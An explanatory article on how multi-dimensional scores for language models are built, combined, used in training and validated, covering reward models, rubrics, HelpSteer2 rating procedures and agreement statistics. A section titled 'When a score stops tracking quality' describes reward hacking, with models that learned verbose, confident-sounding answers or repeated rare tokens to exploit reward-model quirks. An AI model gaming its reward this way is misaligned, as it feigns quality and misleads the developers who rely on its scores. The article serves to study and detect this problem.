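# Multi-dimensional scores for steering language models: how they are built, used and validated

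## What a multi-dimensional score is and how it acts on a language model

A multi-dimensional score is a set of ratings of a language model's response on several qualities, such as safety and helpfulness. Developers use these ratings to train a model, or to choose and shape its responses after training. The practice grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of a model's responses to guide its training and became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that RLHF relies on judgements because nobody can write a precise formula for a good answer, but people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves.

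RLHF usually compresses judgements about a response's different qualities into a single number. A multi-dimensional score has a separate number for each quality, at least until it becomes necessary to choose between them.

### The basic terms

A prompt is the text a user gives the model, and a response is the text the model returns. Suppose a prompt asks how to get rid of a wasp nest under a roof. Response A gives complete, easy instructions that involve pouring petrol into the nest. Response B only advises calling a pest controller. On a scale from 0 to 4, a rater might give A a 4 for helpfulness and a 1 for safety, and B a 1 for helpfulness and a 4 for safety. Helpfulness and safety are the dimensions of the score. With helpfulness written first, A scores (4, 1) and B scores (1, 4).

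A scorer is the person or model that produces the ratings. Models do most of the scoring because people are slow and expensive. A reward model is trained on human or AI ratings to predict what rating a response would get. A judge is a language model that rates a response by following written instructions.

Those instructions often include a rubric, a list of criteria that are usually weighted and often specific to one prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. It includes a hard rule that the response must give exactly five distinct artefacts and a principle that it should be precise without irrelevant detail. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, generated questions from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents and gave each question a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria.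 Their judge scored each criterion separately, so each rubric worked as a small set of dimensions made for one question.

The policy is the language model that developers are training or steering. One dimension is rarely enough. For example, *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a comparison model that was rewarded only for harmlessness during training. It refused most prompts, so it scored highest on harmlessness and lowest on helpfulness among the methods compared. Response B has the same problem to a lesser degree.

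### The single-number baseline

The standard way to get one number starts with comparisons. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons published in 1952, then turns the picks into rewards. It gives each response y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

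P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

The probability is 50 percent when the two rewards are equal and about 73 percent when A's reward is higher by 1. Developers train the reward model by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choices people made. This pushes the reward of each chosen response above that of the rejected one.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to the wasp prompt changes no predicted preference, so the comparisons cannot determine the overall reward level for that prompt. If a wasp answer has a reward of 2 and a tax answer has a reward of 5, the tax answer is therefore not necessarily better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

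In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) worked out when it matters that a reward can be shifted by a different amount for each prompt. For a prompt x and response y, they write the shifted reward as r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where c can be any function of the prompt alone. The two rewards have the same Bradley–Terry loss and rank the responses to each prompt identically. But if a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps the top 30 percent, c moves all the responses to a prompt up or down the list together and can change which ones are kept. Fitting a reward model by regression to numerical ratings constrains c more, because shifting a prompt's rewards away from its ratings increases the error.

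In practice, the levels are more informative than the theory guarantees. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six existing reward models, three trained on comparisons and three on ratings, and used each to select 30 percent of the responses to 378 prompts. The selected sets had a mean human helpfulness rating of 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, against 2.83 for random selection. They then removed each prompt's level by subtracting the average score of other, separately generated responses to it. Helpfulness fell for all six models, by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three trained on comparisons. The scores from those three evidently contained some information about which prompts had good answers.

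This should not be relied on too heavily, though, because Bradley–Terry rewards are comparable by construction only within one prompt, and any comparison across prompts has to be checked. In the same study, a score threshold that kept 30 percent of the responses in one half of the dataset kept 46 to 60 percent in a different dataset for five of the six models. When the researchers trained small models on the same pairs of responses, the set selected using regression on the ratings was rated 0.18 points higher than the set selected using Bradley–Terry training.

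Comparisons also lose information. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that once developers convert ratings into pairs, a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. The label also doesn't record the reason for the choice. If someone prefers response A, developers can't tell from the label whether that person accepted the petrol for the sake of clear instructions or missed it.

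### What several numbers add

A multi-dimensional scorer returns one number per dimension. It is trained on data with a separate rating for each dimension, such as HelpSteer2, a public dataset that covers helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and other qualities.

The most immediate benefit of scoring dimensions separately is that it helps developers diagnose problems. Wang and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose high score for a response comes 40 percent from helpfulness and 60 percent from length. A developer who sees that split can tell that the model favours long answers. *LexReward* (2026), a framework for Chinese legal language models, trains a separate reward model for each of its three dimensions, partly so that developers can tell where the quality of legal answers is improving and where it is still poor.

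Separate numbers also leave the priorities open. Add a response C to the wasp example, which recommends a shop-bought foam, applied from a distance, and scores (3, 3). The simplest combining rule, meaning a formula that turns the dimensions into one number, is a weighted sum. The winner depends on the weights:

| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | A (4, 1) | B (1, 4) | C (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
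| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

Wang and colleagues let the weights vary with the prompt, reasoning that safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily trigger an unsafe response and much less when a student wants help with mathematics. The right weights may also differ between people. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, observe that helpfulness, harmlessness and humour trade off against one another and that different users want different trade-offs.

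None of the three wasp responses beats another on both dimensions. Together they form a Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one dimension without losing on another. A fourth response rated (2, 2) would fall outside it, since C is better on both dimensions. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) presents a training method that provably converges to a point with a closely related property. Solving the technical problem of reaching the front still leaves a choice among the points on it, which is a decision about values that cannot be made from the ratings alone.

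Finally, a developer can set a separate limit on each score. For example, they can require a safety rating of at least 3 and pick the most helpful response that passes, which selects C and rules out A however helpful A is. With a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can make up for a low safety rating. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents a training method that maximises one main objective while keeping the others above adjustable lower bounds.

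### What several numbers cost

A multi-dimensional score requires more labels than a single-number score. According to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, ratings on several qualities are also harder to collect than simple choices between two responses, because careful human ratings do not scale easily and ratings by language models tend to be of lower quality. Limited training data make the scorer weaker. When Zhang and colleagues combined a single-number reward model with a separately trained multi-dimensional one and used the result to pick the best of many responses, the combination did worse than the single-number model alone.

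A multi-dimensional score also requires someone to choose and justify a rule for combining the dimensions, and to validate each dimension separately. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tested reward models on six tasks, each aimed at a different dimension of preference, and found that they often struggled to capture several of them. Bhattarai and colleagues note that a judge's errors average out across criteria only when they are at least partly independent. For example, a judge that overrates confident prose may overrate it on every criterion.

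### Where a score can act

A score can enter the life of a model at six points:

- In data filtering, developers score a pool of existing responses and keep the best-rated ones as training examples.
- In preference training, the scorer marks the better and worse response in each pair, and a method such as the one in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) trains the policy on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model in the training loop.
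- In reinforcement learning, the policy produces new responses, the scorer rates them, and each update makes highly rated responses more likely.
- In best-of-N sampling, the policy produces N responses to one prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score, leaving the model itself unchanged.
- In guided decoding, the scorer rates partial responses as the model produces them, and the system abandons the low-scoring branches.
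- With requested values, developers train the policy on prompts that state the desired ratings or weights, so that a user can later ask for a different balance by changing the prompt.

Reinforcement learning from feedback repeats its cycle of responding, scoring and updating over many batches of prompts. Developers usually penalize the model for drifting too far from the original model, because a model optimized strongly for reward can otherwise start producing repetitive or nonsensical text.

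Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to calculate the update. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and usually divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose four responses to the wasp prompt earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The average is 3, so before any division the responses receive −2, −1, 0 and +3. The update makes the last response more likely and the first two less likely. Bhattarai and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question. Their judge scored them on each criterion, and they divided each response's total points by the maximum possible to get the single reward that GRPO uses.

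Adding 10 to all four rewards would not change the GRPO result. The same holds for best-of-N and for ranking pairs, so all three can use a scorer whose levels are arbitrary from prompt to prompt. Data filtering can be affected, because it may compare scores across prompts. In Lambert's example, there are five prompts with four responses each. Keeping the best response per prompt retains one response to every prompt, while keeping the top five overall retains two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. With Bradley–Terry rewards, the second selection could be due only to an arbitrary shift in the scores between prompts.

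### When a score stops tracking quality

Training and selection maximise a proxy score, a number that stands in for the quality developers want, but the score can rise without that quality improving. Lambert describes models that learned to give verbose, confident-sounding responses, which scored well without being more helpful, and models that repeated rare tokens because a quirk in the reward model gave those tokens high scores. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score without the improvement it was meant to track. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. In reward hacking, the policy may score better on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score is a flawed measure of quality.

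To detect whether a policy is exploiting the scorer, researchers check the proxy score against a stronger or independent reference score kept out of training. If the proxy keeps rising while the reference falls, the policy is exploiting the scorer. Zhang and colleagues argue that using several dimensions makes exploitation harder, because a policy can no longer score well by increasing helpfulness alone. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the dimensions being distinct and on no single dimension dominating the combined score.

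Anyone who builds or adopts a multi-dimensional score therefore has three questions to answer.

1. Does each dimension measure what its name says? Wang and colleagues found that most of the dimensions in their reward model correlated strongly with verbosity, so a number labelled "helpfulness" may partly be a measure of length.
2. Does a better-rated scorer yield better responses? In one of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments, the reward model that was best at ranking responses within a prompt, with 76.1 percent accuracy against 75.3, selected a set of responses that people had rated 0.12 points lower.
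3. Does the score still mean anything after a model has been trained against it? A scorer can agree closely with people on ordinary responses and still fail on the unusual ones that a policy finds by searching for high scores.

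## Choosing which dimensions to score

Most developers start from an existing list of dimensions. The best known is "helpful, honest and harmless", or HHH. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, chose these three because they are easy to remember and seem to capture most of what people want from an AI system, but also called them "subtle and ambiguous". The three also overlap. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that honesty makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to cause serious harm.

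In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) chose only helpfulness and harmlessness as dimensions, because they thought methods other than human feedback might suit honesty better. In one set of conversations, crowdworkers asked for help and picked the "more helpful and honest" of two responses. In another, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. The prompts probably explain part of this, because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when someone asks for help robbing a bank but not when they ask about grammar.

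Researchers at Nvidia broke helpfulness down further. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had people rate responses from 0 to 4 on overall helpfulness and on four qualities expected to contribute to it. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept all five and added a pass-or-fail safety check to the raters' instructions. *ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) split quality into four dimensions to make the ratings less ambiguous, and had GPT-4 rate each one from 1 to 5.

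More specialised systems need other dimensions. An agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools such as web search or a file system, can cause harm before it responds to the user. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores an agent's choice of tools and the inputs it gives them, as well as its final response. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a score for AI search on the Chinese social platform RedNote. Its 20 criteria are split into a layer of constraints that a response must meet to be usable and a layer of objectives that make a usable response better.

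| Set | Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | Helpful | Attempts the task concisely, asks follow-up questions, redirects ill-informed requests |
| | Honest | Gives accurate information with the right level of confidence, and is candid about the model's own abilities |
| | Harmless | Avoids offence and discrimination, refuses dangerous requests, takes care with sensitive advice |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness | Overall usefulness |
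| | Correctness | Has no factual mistakes and covers everything the prompt required |
| | Coherence | Is clear and consistent, without repetition |
| | Complexity | Runs from language a child can follow to the language of an expert |
| | Verbosity | Runs from succinct to wordy, given what the prompt calls for |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Meets the goal and restrictions of the task |
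| | Truthfulness | Fits the prompt and real-world knowledge, without contradicting itself |
| | Honesty | Expresses uncertainty where the model does not know |
| | Helpfulness | Gives a useful and correct answer |
| Agents (RUBAS) | Tool-use safety | Avoids unauthorised tools and unsafe sequences of actions |
| | Argument safety | Gives tools correct and non-malicious inputs |
| | Response safety | Replies safely, even when a tool has returned something wrong or unsafe |
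| | Helpfulness | Achieves legitimate goals without unsafe methods |
| Search (RedNote) | Bottom-line constraints | Is factually grounded, logically consistent, and of acceptable format and length |
| | Behavioural objectives | Answers the question asked, uses relevant evidence, covers several angles, puts the main answer first |

The same name can mean different things in different sets of dimensions. HHH includes accuracy under honesty, while UltraFeedback puts it under truthfulness. Helpfulness rates the response as a whole in HelpSteer but is only one of four parts of the assessment in UltraFeedback. A developer who pools "helpfulness" ratings from several datasets may therefore be mixing different quantities.

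### Fixed lists, open vocabularies and prompt-specific criteria

With a short fixed list, raters answer the same questions about every response. Scores are easy to compare because a 3 for coherence has the same written definition for a poem as for a summary, so developers can average coherence scores over thousands of prompts and track them from one model to the next. A fixed list also reduces the work, since one set of instructions covers all the labelling and one reward model can produce all the scores in a single pass. However, a short list leaves some faults without a dimension of their own. If a response ignored the user's deadline, raters using HelpSteer's five dimensions could record this only by lowering the score for helpfulness or correctness, without showing why.

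An open vocabulary lets the developer name the dimension at scoring time. *RewardAnything* (2025) defines the task formally. The scorer receives a principle P in ordinary language, a prompt Q and several responses X₁ to Xₖ, and gives each response a score S(P, Q, Xᵢ) for how well it follows the principle. The scorer should also handle principles that were not in its training data.

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) built such a vocabulary from written feedback by more than 7,000 people. A language model listed the qualities, or "principles", each comment mentioned, quoted the supporting words, and recorded whether the response had each quality. The researchers used yes-or-no answers because people struggle to agree on the difference between "concise" and "very concise". They kept a principle only if every other person who reviewed the same response raised something similar. This cut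 about 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, with 1,414 distinct wordings. Clarity, accuracy and relevance were the most common themes. The filter guards against individual quirks, but it also removes real problems that only one reader noticed.

The same study gives some evidence of how much the flexibility helps. On JudgeBench, which mostly tests correctness, a reward model trained on the single principle of helpfulness scored 71.4. One trained on the open vocabulary scored 76.3 when the researchers supplied a suitable principle for each category of question, but only 70.9 when they used "accuracy of information" for every question. Most of the benefit on this test therefore came from matching the principle to the task, which someone has to do. The study compared the open vocabulary with only one fixed principle, so we can't tell how a good list of five would have done. Each judgement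 takes the model less than a tenth of a second, but scoring ten principles takes ten judgements.

Criteria written for each prompt can give the broadest coverage. For a request to plan a wedding, they can include the budget, the number of guests and the date. According to *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric-based reward models, expert-written criteria tend to be good but expensive, while the quality of model-written ones depends on the model's knowledge and how developers prompt it. The compute needed for scoring typically grows in proportion to the number of criteria. Criteria fixed before training can also miss new failures that appear as the policy changes. *AdaPRA* (2026), a paper on data science agents, addresses a related problem by letting the judge revise the rubrics it receives.

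Scores based on prompt-specific criteria are not directly comparable across prompts. A wedding plan that meets 80 percent of its criteria is not necessarily as good as an answer to a tax question that meets 80 percent of its own. As with Bradley–Terry rewards, this is a problem mainly when developers make such comparisons, for example to filter data or report progress over time.

Combining fixed dimensions with task-specific criteria is often sensible. Loye and colleagues use four fixed dimensions, but for each task a language model selects the relevant ones and writes yes-or-no criteria under them, such as whether the agent called a particular tool. Developers can still see whether a problem lies in tool use or in the final response, but scores are only loosely comparable between tasks because the criteria differ.

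### How much depends on a definition

OpenAI's safe-completion training teaches models to help as far as safety rules allow, so it depends heavily on what counts as help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives a response a high helpfulness score if it does well on either direct or indirect helpfulness. Direct helpfulness is how fully the response carries out the user's stated task. Indirect helpfulness is how well it supports the user's underlying wellbeing and goals, through useful alternatives and well-explained refusals.

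One of their prompts is a request for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. GPT-5 declined to give the figures, but referred the user to fire-safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. That response can score well for indirect help. If helpfulness meant only completing the task, it would score about as badly as a bare "I can't help with that", and training would not favour the better refusal. Counting indirect help would also affect the wasp example, where response B earned only 1 for helpfulness because it advised calling a pest controller.

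Yuan and colleagues used a narrower definition of helpfulness when they tested the finished models. The grader rated how useful each response was for the user's stated goal, and the reported averages included only safe responses. This is a good precaution, since a model that had only learned to refuse gracefully should gain much less under this definition than under the broader one. But anyone who reads "helpfulness improved" needs to know which definition was used.

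A judge can also score qualities that a dimension's definition doesn't include. Cui and colleagues define instruction following as agreement with the task's goal and restrictions. One of their prompts asked for the general consensus on when to take vitamin D supplements. One response gave the consensus, but GPT-4, the judge, marked it down because it "could provide more detail" on what affects the timing. Two longer responses got full marks. The user hadn't asked for that detail, so the score partly measured thoroughness.

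It helps to write down what a dimension excludes, with an example near the boundary. HelpSteer2's instructions do this for verbosity by explaining that two responses of the same length can get different ratings if one prompt called for a long answer and the other for a short one. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. That was reasonable for a study of training methods, but a developer who does the same will struggle to explain what the scores measure.

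### Tests to apply before labelling

A developer can check a draft list against a few dozen real responses before paying for thousands of labels.

For each pair of dimensions, the developer should try to find or write a response that is high on one and low on the other. If nobody can, the two dimensions probably measure the same thing. Coherence and correctness are easy to separate. An example response in HelpSteer2's instructions tells someone with eczema that their "body and soul may be tainted", and it gets 3 for coherence and 0 for correctness. Helpfulness and correctness are harder to separate. Correctness in HelpSteer2 includes completing the task, so a fully correct response can hardly be useless, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.94. Scoring factual accuracy apart from completeness would probably lower that correlation.

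For some dimensions, such as verbosity and complexity, the best score depends on the prompt. In HelpSteer, a one-word answer to a yes-or-no question gets 0 for verbosity but may be perfect. A policy rewarded for verbosity would learn to pad its answers, and one penalised for it would leave out details that people need. The right complexity depends on the reader, since a child and a physicist need different explanations of gravity. Developers can keep such a dimension as a description and let users request a level, or they can score how well the level fits the prompt. Wu and colleagues only check that the length falls within an acceptable range.

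Some dimensions are relevant only to certain prompts. Open Assistant, an earlier dataset built by volunteers, included ratings for creativity and humour. Wang and colleagues argued that these qualities can improve a story but add nothing to text classification, and may do harm in formal business settings. A rater who has to score the humour of a tax calculation will either guess or give it 0, which penalises a good response. Raters need a "not applicable" option, and the rule that combines the scores has to skip those entries instead of counting them as zeros.

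**Does the dimension still vary among today's responses?** In the first HelpSteer dataset, coherence averaged 3.30 out of 4. In HelpSteer2, which used stronger models, it averaged 3.64. Its standard deviation was 0.65, compared with 1.27 for helpfulness. When most responses get nearly full marks, the scores do little to distinguish better responses from worse ones. The developer can drop the dimension, reduce it to a pass-or-fail check, or look for harder prompts. But a safety dimension should stay even if 99 percent of responses pass, because the rare failures are serious. The developer should seek out prompts that produce those failures, as Bai and colleagues did by inviting people to provoke their models.

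A collection of bad responses is the best place to find failures that no dimension covers. Wu and colleagues took failures reported by RedNote's users and sorted them by cause. In one example, a user in January 2026 wanted to hear a song for free, and an earlier version of the system recommended a radio premiere that had taken place the previous August. The advice came from the retrieved documents, so a check that only compared the response with its sources would have passed it.

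An overall rating also helps developers find gaps in the set of dimensions. In the first HelpSteer dataset, the four narrower dimensions accounted for 73 percent of the variation in overall helpfulness. The rest comes from some mixture of inconsistent rating and qualities that the four dimensions miss. To identify those qualities, developers can read the responses whose overall rating is far from what the other ratings predict and look for a problem they share.

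### A worked case: a medical assistant

Suppose a developer is building an assistant that answers health questions from the public, and drafts five dimensions: helpfulness, accuracy, safety, empathy and thoroughness.

Accuracy and safety are clearly different. An accurate list of the causes of chest pain is unsafe if it doesn't tell someone with crushing pain to call an ambulance. Helpfulness and accuracy overlap too much, because few people would describe wrong medical advice as helpful overall. The developer therefore narrows helpfulness to whether the response addresses the decision the person faces, which a response can do well while getting a fact wrong.

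Thoroughness is not always good. A parent whose toddler has swallowed a button battery needs to hear "go to an emergency department now", and a full account of battery injuries would make that instruction easier to miss. Safety has a similar problem if raters take it to mean caution, because an assistant that told everyone with a cold to go to hospital would get the top score. The developer drops thoroughness and splits safety into a check for dangerous instructions and a rating of whether the response conveys the right urgency.

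Empathy matters to someone with a frightening diagnosis but hardly matters to someone asking how to store insulin. If nearly every trial response shows empathy, a pass-or-fail check is enough.

The developer then reads the worst trial responses with a clinician and finds two failures that the draft missed. The assistant recommended ibuprofen without asking about pregnancy or other medicines, and it presented a disputed treatment as settled. The HHH definitions already mention follow-up questions and well-judged confidence, so the developer can base two new dimensions on them.

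| Revised dimension | Question for the rater | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | If its facts are right, does the response address what this person needs to decide or do? | 0 to 4 |
| Accuracy | Are the medical claims correct and current? | 0 to 4 |
| Urgency | Does it recommend the level of care that a clinician would? | 0 to 4, losing points for too much or too little |
| Missing information | Does it ask for facts that would change the advice? | 0 to 4, or not applicable |
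| Confidence | Does it sound as certain as the evidence allows? | 0 to 4 |
| Dangerous instructions | Could following any instruction in it seriously harm this person? | Pass or fail |
| Consideration | Is the tone considerate? | Pass or fail, or not applicable |

The right urgency depends on the prompt, so clinicians could add a criterion under that heading for each prompt, such as whether the response tells the parent to go to an emergency department immediately. Raters using the revised list may still mark a response down twice for failing to ask about pregnancy, because the omission also makes the response less useful. The developer could tell them to ignore missing questions when they rate usefulness, and test that instruction on another small batch before ordering the full set of labels.

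## Collecting ratings on each dimension

After choosing the dimensions, a developer needs people or models to rate thousands of responses on them. HelpSteer2 is a useful example because its paper gives the full rating instructions and reports how closely raters agreed before and after data cleaning.

### The HelpSteer2 procedure

Wang and colleagues took most of their prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. They hired about 1,000 raters in the United States through a contractor, Scale AI, and removed prompts that these raters could not be expected to judge, such as those in other languages or containing code. The work then had seven steps:

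1. Each rater saw a prompt with two responses and rated one after the other. The first HelpSteer dataset had four responses per prompt, which made the task more demanding. Rating two in sequence also helps people keep their scores consistent, since a much better response should get a much higher score.
2. The rater scored each response from 0 to 4 on five dimensions, using a written description of every score. For example, a 2 for helpfulness means that the response is partially helpful but misses the overall goal in some way. Checkboxes recorded specific faults, such as contradictions or missing information.
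3. At least three people rated each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it. The average was 3.41 raters per response.
4. The researchers and Scale AI clarified the instructions as difficult cases came up. One question was whether coherence should take earlier turns of the conversation into account.
5. If a response had more than three ratings, they kept the three that agreed most.
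6. At least two people reviewed each set of ratings. Scale AI removed ratings by people it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others.
7. The researchers dropped a prompt and both its responses if the helpfulness scores for either response still differed by more than 2 points. This removed about 10 percent of the samples.

The final dataset has 21,362 rated responses to 10,681 prompts. Scale AI and the researchers discarded about half of the ratings, so a developer who wants three good ratings per response should expect to collect about six.

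### Measuring agreement

Two raters who give a response 3 and 4 disagree much less than two who give it 0 and 4. Even people who rate at random will sometimes agree. Quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa takes account of both facts. For two raters, the formula is

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Oᵢⱼ is the share of responses that the first rater scored i and the second scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, which is the first rater's overall share of i's times the second rater's overall share of j's. The weight wᵢⱼ makes a gap of 4 points count 16 times as much as a gap of 1. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree no better than chance, and negative if they do worse.

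Suppose two people rate five responses on two dimensions:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Response 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, first rater | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Helpfulness, second rater | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence, first rater | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Coherence, second rater | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The raters' helpfulness scores differ by 1 point on two of the five responses, so the average squared gap is 2/5 = 0.4. Pairing each of the first rater's scores with each of the second's gives 25 pairs, with an average squared gap of 130/25 = 5.2. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.4/5.2 = 0.92.

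On coherence, the raters again differ by 1 point on two responses. But nearly all the scores are 4, so the 25 pairs have an average squared gap of only 8/25 = 0.32, and kappa is 1 − 0.4/0.32 = −0.25. A low kappa can mean that the raters were careless or that the responses hardly differed. Either way, the ratings are a poor guide to which response is better, but better instructions will only help if the raters were careless.

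Wang and colleagues reported kappa at three stages:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After dropping disputed responses | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The figure for coherence is low partly because the scores varied little, with most responses close to 4. A rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that two raters were typically less than a point apart on both coherence and helpfulness.

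### How filtering raises kappa

Clearer instructions probably made people rate more consistently. But keeping the three closest ratings, removing people who often disagreed and dropping disputed responses all raise kappa even if nobody rates more consistently. The first rise in kappa for helpfulness, from 0.465 to 0.706, reflects both better rating and selection, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

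The second rise, to 0.791, came from selection alone. The final filter used only helpfulness scores. Kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, which is closely correlated with helpfulness, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity.

Keeping only the ratings that are closest together can greatly inflate agreement. If five people rated every response at random from 0 to 4 and the developer always kept the closest three ratings, the kept ratings would have a kappa of about 0.8, although they would contain no information about the responses. HelpSteer2 is much less exposed to this problem, because its average of 3.41 raters per response implies that only about a fifth of the responses had five.

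Filtering increased the measured agreement between raters in a companion dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked raters which of two responses was better, and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The raw answers had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three closest answers for each task and dropping the 10 percent of tasks where these were still far apart raised kappa to 0.843. Also leaving out tasks with no clear overall preference raised it to 0.878.

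Filtering can still be worthwhile, because a model trained on contradictory ratings may learn little from them. But 0.878 describes only the judgements kept after filtering, and 0.489 is a better guide to how much two new raters would agree on a new pair. A developer should report both figures. It would also help to have new people rate a random sample of all the responses, including the discarded ones, under the final instructions.

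### Ratings, comparisons and yes-or-no answers

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the same people rated and compared the same responses. The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of preference, so the two formats measured much the same thing. But comparisons captured smaller differences than ratings did. Wang and colleagues found that people consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

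The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of responses. Rating ten responses takes ten judgements per dimension, but comparing every pair takes 45. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) suggests that comparisons may also favour assertive or rhetorically striking responses. The order of the responses can also affect the choice. Raters in HelpSteer2-Preference chose the second response in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent, although stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

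Yes-or-no questions are often easier to agree on. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had crowdworkers check each question and answer against 14 categories of harm and label it safe or unsafe. The crowdworkers then ranked responses to the same question separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, which gave the kind of data that Safe RLHF training needs. They agreed on 81.68 percent of the safety labels, but on only 62.39 percent of the helpfulness comparisons and 60.91 percent of the harmlessness comparisons. Guessing would give roughly 50 percent agreement on any of these two-way choices.

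A safe-or-unsafe label treats a mildly rude reply and instructions for making a weapon as equally bad. Yes-or-no labels therefore suit firm rules and serious faults, while ratings suit qualities that come in degrees. Comparing responses with each other is most useful when they are so close that they would get the same rating.

### Turning written comments into yes-or-no answers

A written comment can explain what is wrong with a response, but turning thousands of comments into consistent training data takes work. For RLBFF, Wang and colleagues started with 40,821 prompts, each with two responses and up to three comments per response. If a reviewer wrote that some code worked but needed inline comments, the aim was to record "includes inline comments: no".

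DeepSeek V3, the language model that extracted the principles, could answer "yes", "no" or "partially" for each one. It had to quote its evidence because it often invented principles in early trials without quotations. A program removed the 2.2 percent of principles whose quotations didn't match the comments closely enough. The researchers also dropped the 13.8 percent marked "partially", since a comment rarely shows whether "partially" means 10 percent or 90 percent.

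The strictest filter kept a principle only if the other reviewers had raised something similar. This accounted for most of the reduction from 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. The researchers used a second model to convert each principle into numbers that represent its meaning, and counted principles as a match if their numbers were similar enough. "Correctness" could therefore match "accuracy of information".

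Three volunteers then checked 126 of the extracted principles against the original comments. By majority vote, they judged 88.9 percent faithful, but they agreed only moderately, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.447. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82 to 93 percent. The check also covered only whether the model had reported each comment correctly, so a principle that faithfully recorded a mistaken comment would pass.

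### Ratings from language models

Language models can rate far more responses than people can. In UltraFeedback, an early large example, GPT-4 rated 255,864 responses on four dimensions. Cui and colleagues tried to make the scores more consistent by giving GPT-4 a written description of each score, showing it all four responses to a prompt together and asking for a reason with every score.

They also had three students compare 400 pairs of responses and choose a winner or a tie. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7 percent of the time, and the students agreed with one another 55 to 58 percent of the time. Guessing would give 33 percent. GPT-4 was therefore about as good as an extra student at judging overall quality, but the test didn't cover its separate scores for dimensions such as honesty. GPT-4 also seems to have been less reliable on reasoning tasks. When an expert checked those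 answers, the results were closer to the students' judgements than to GPT-4's.

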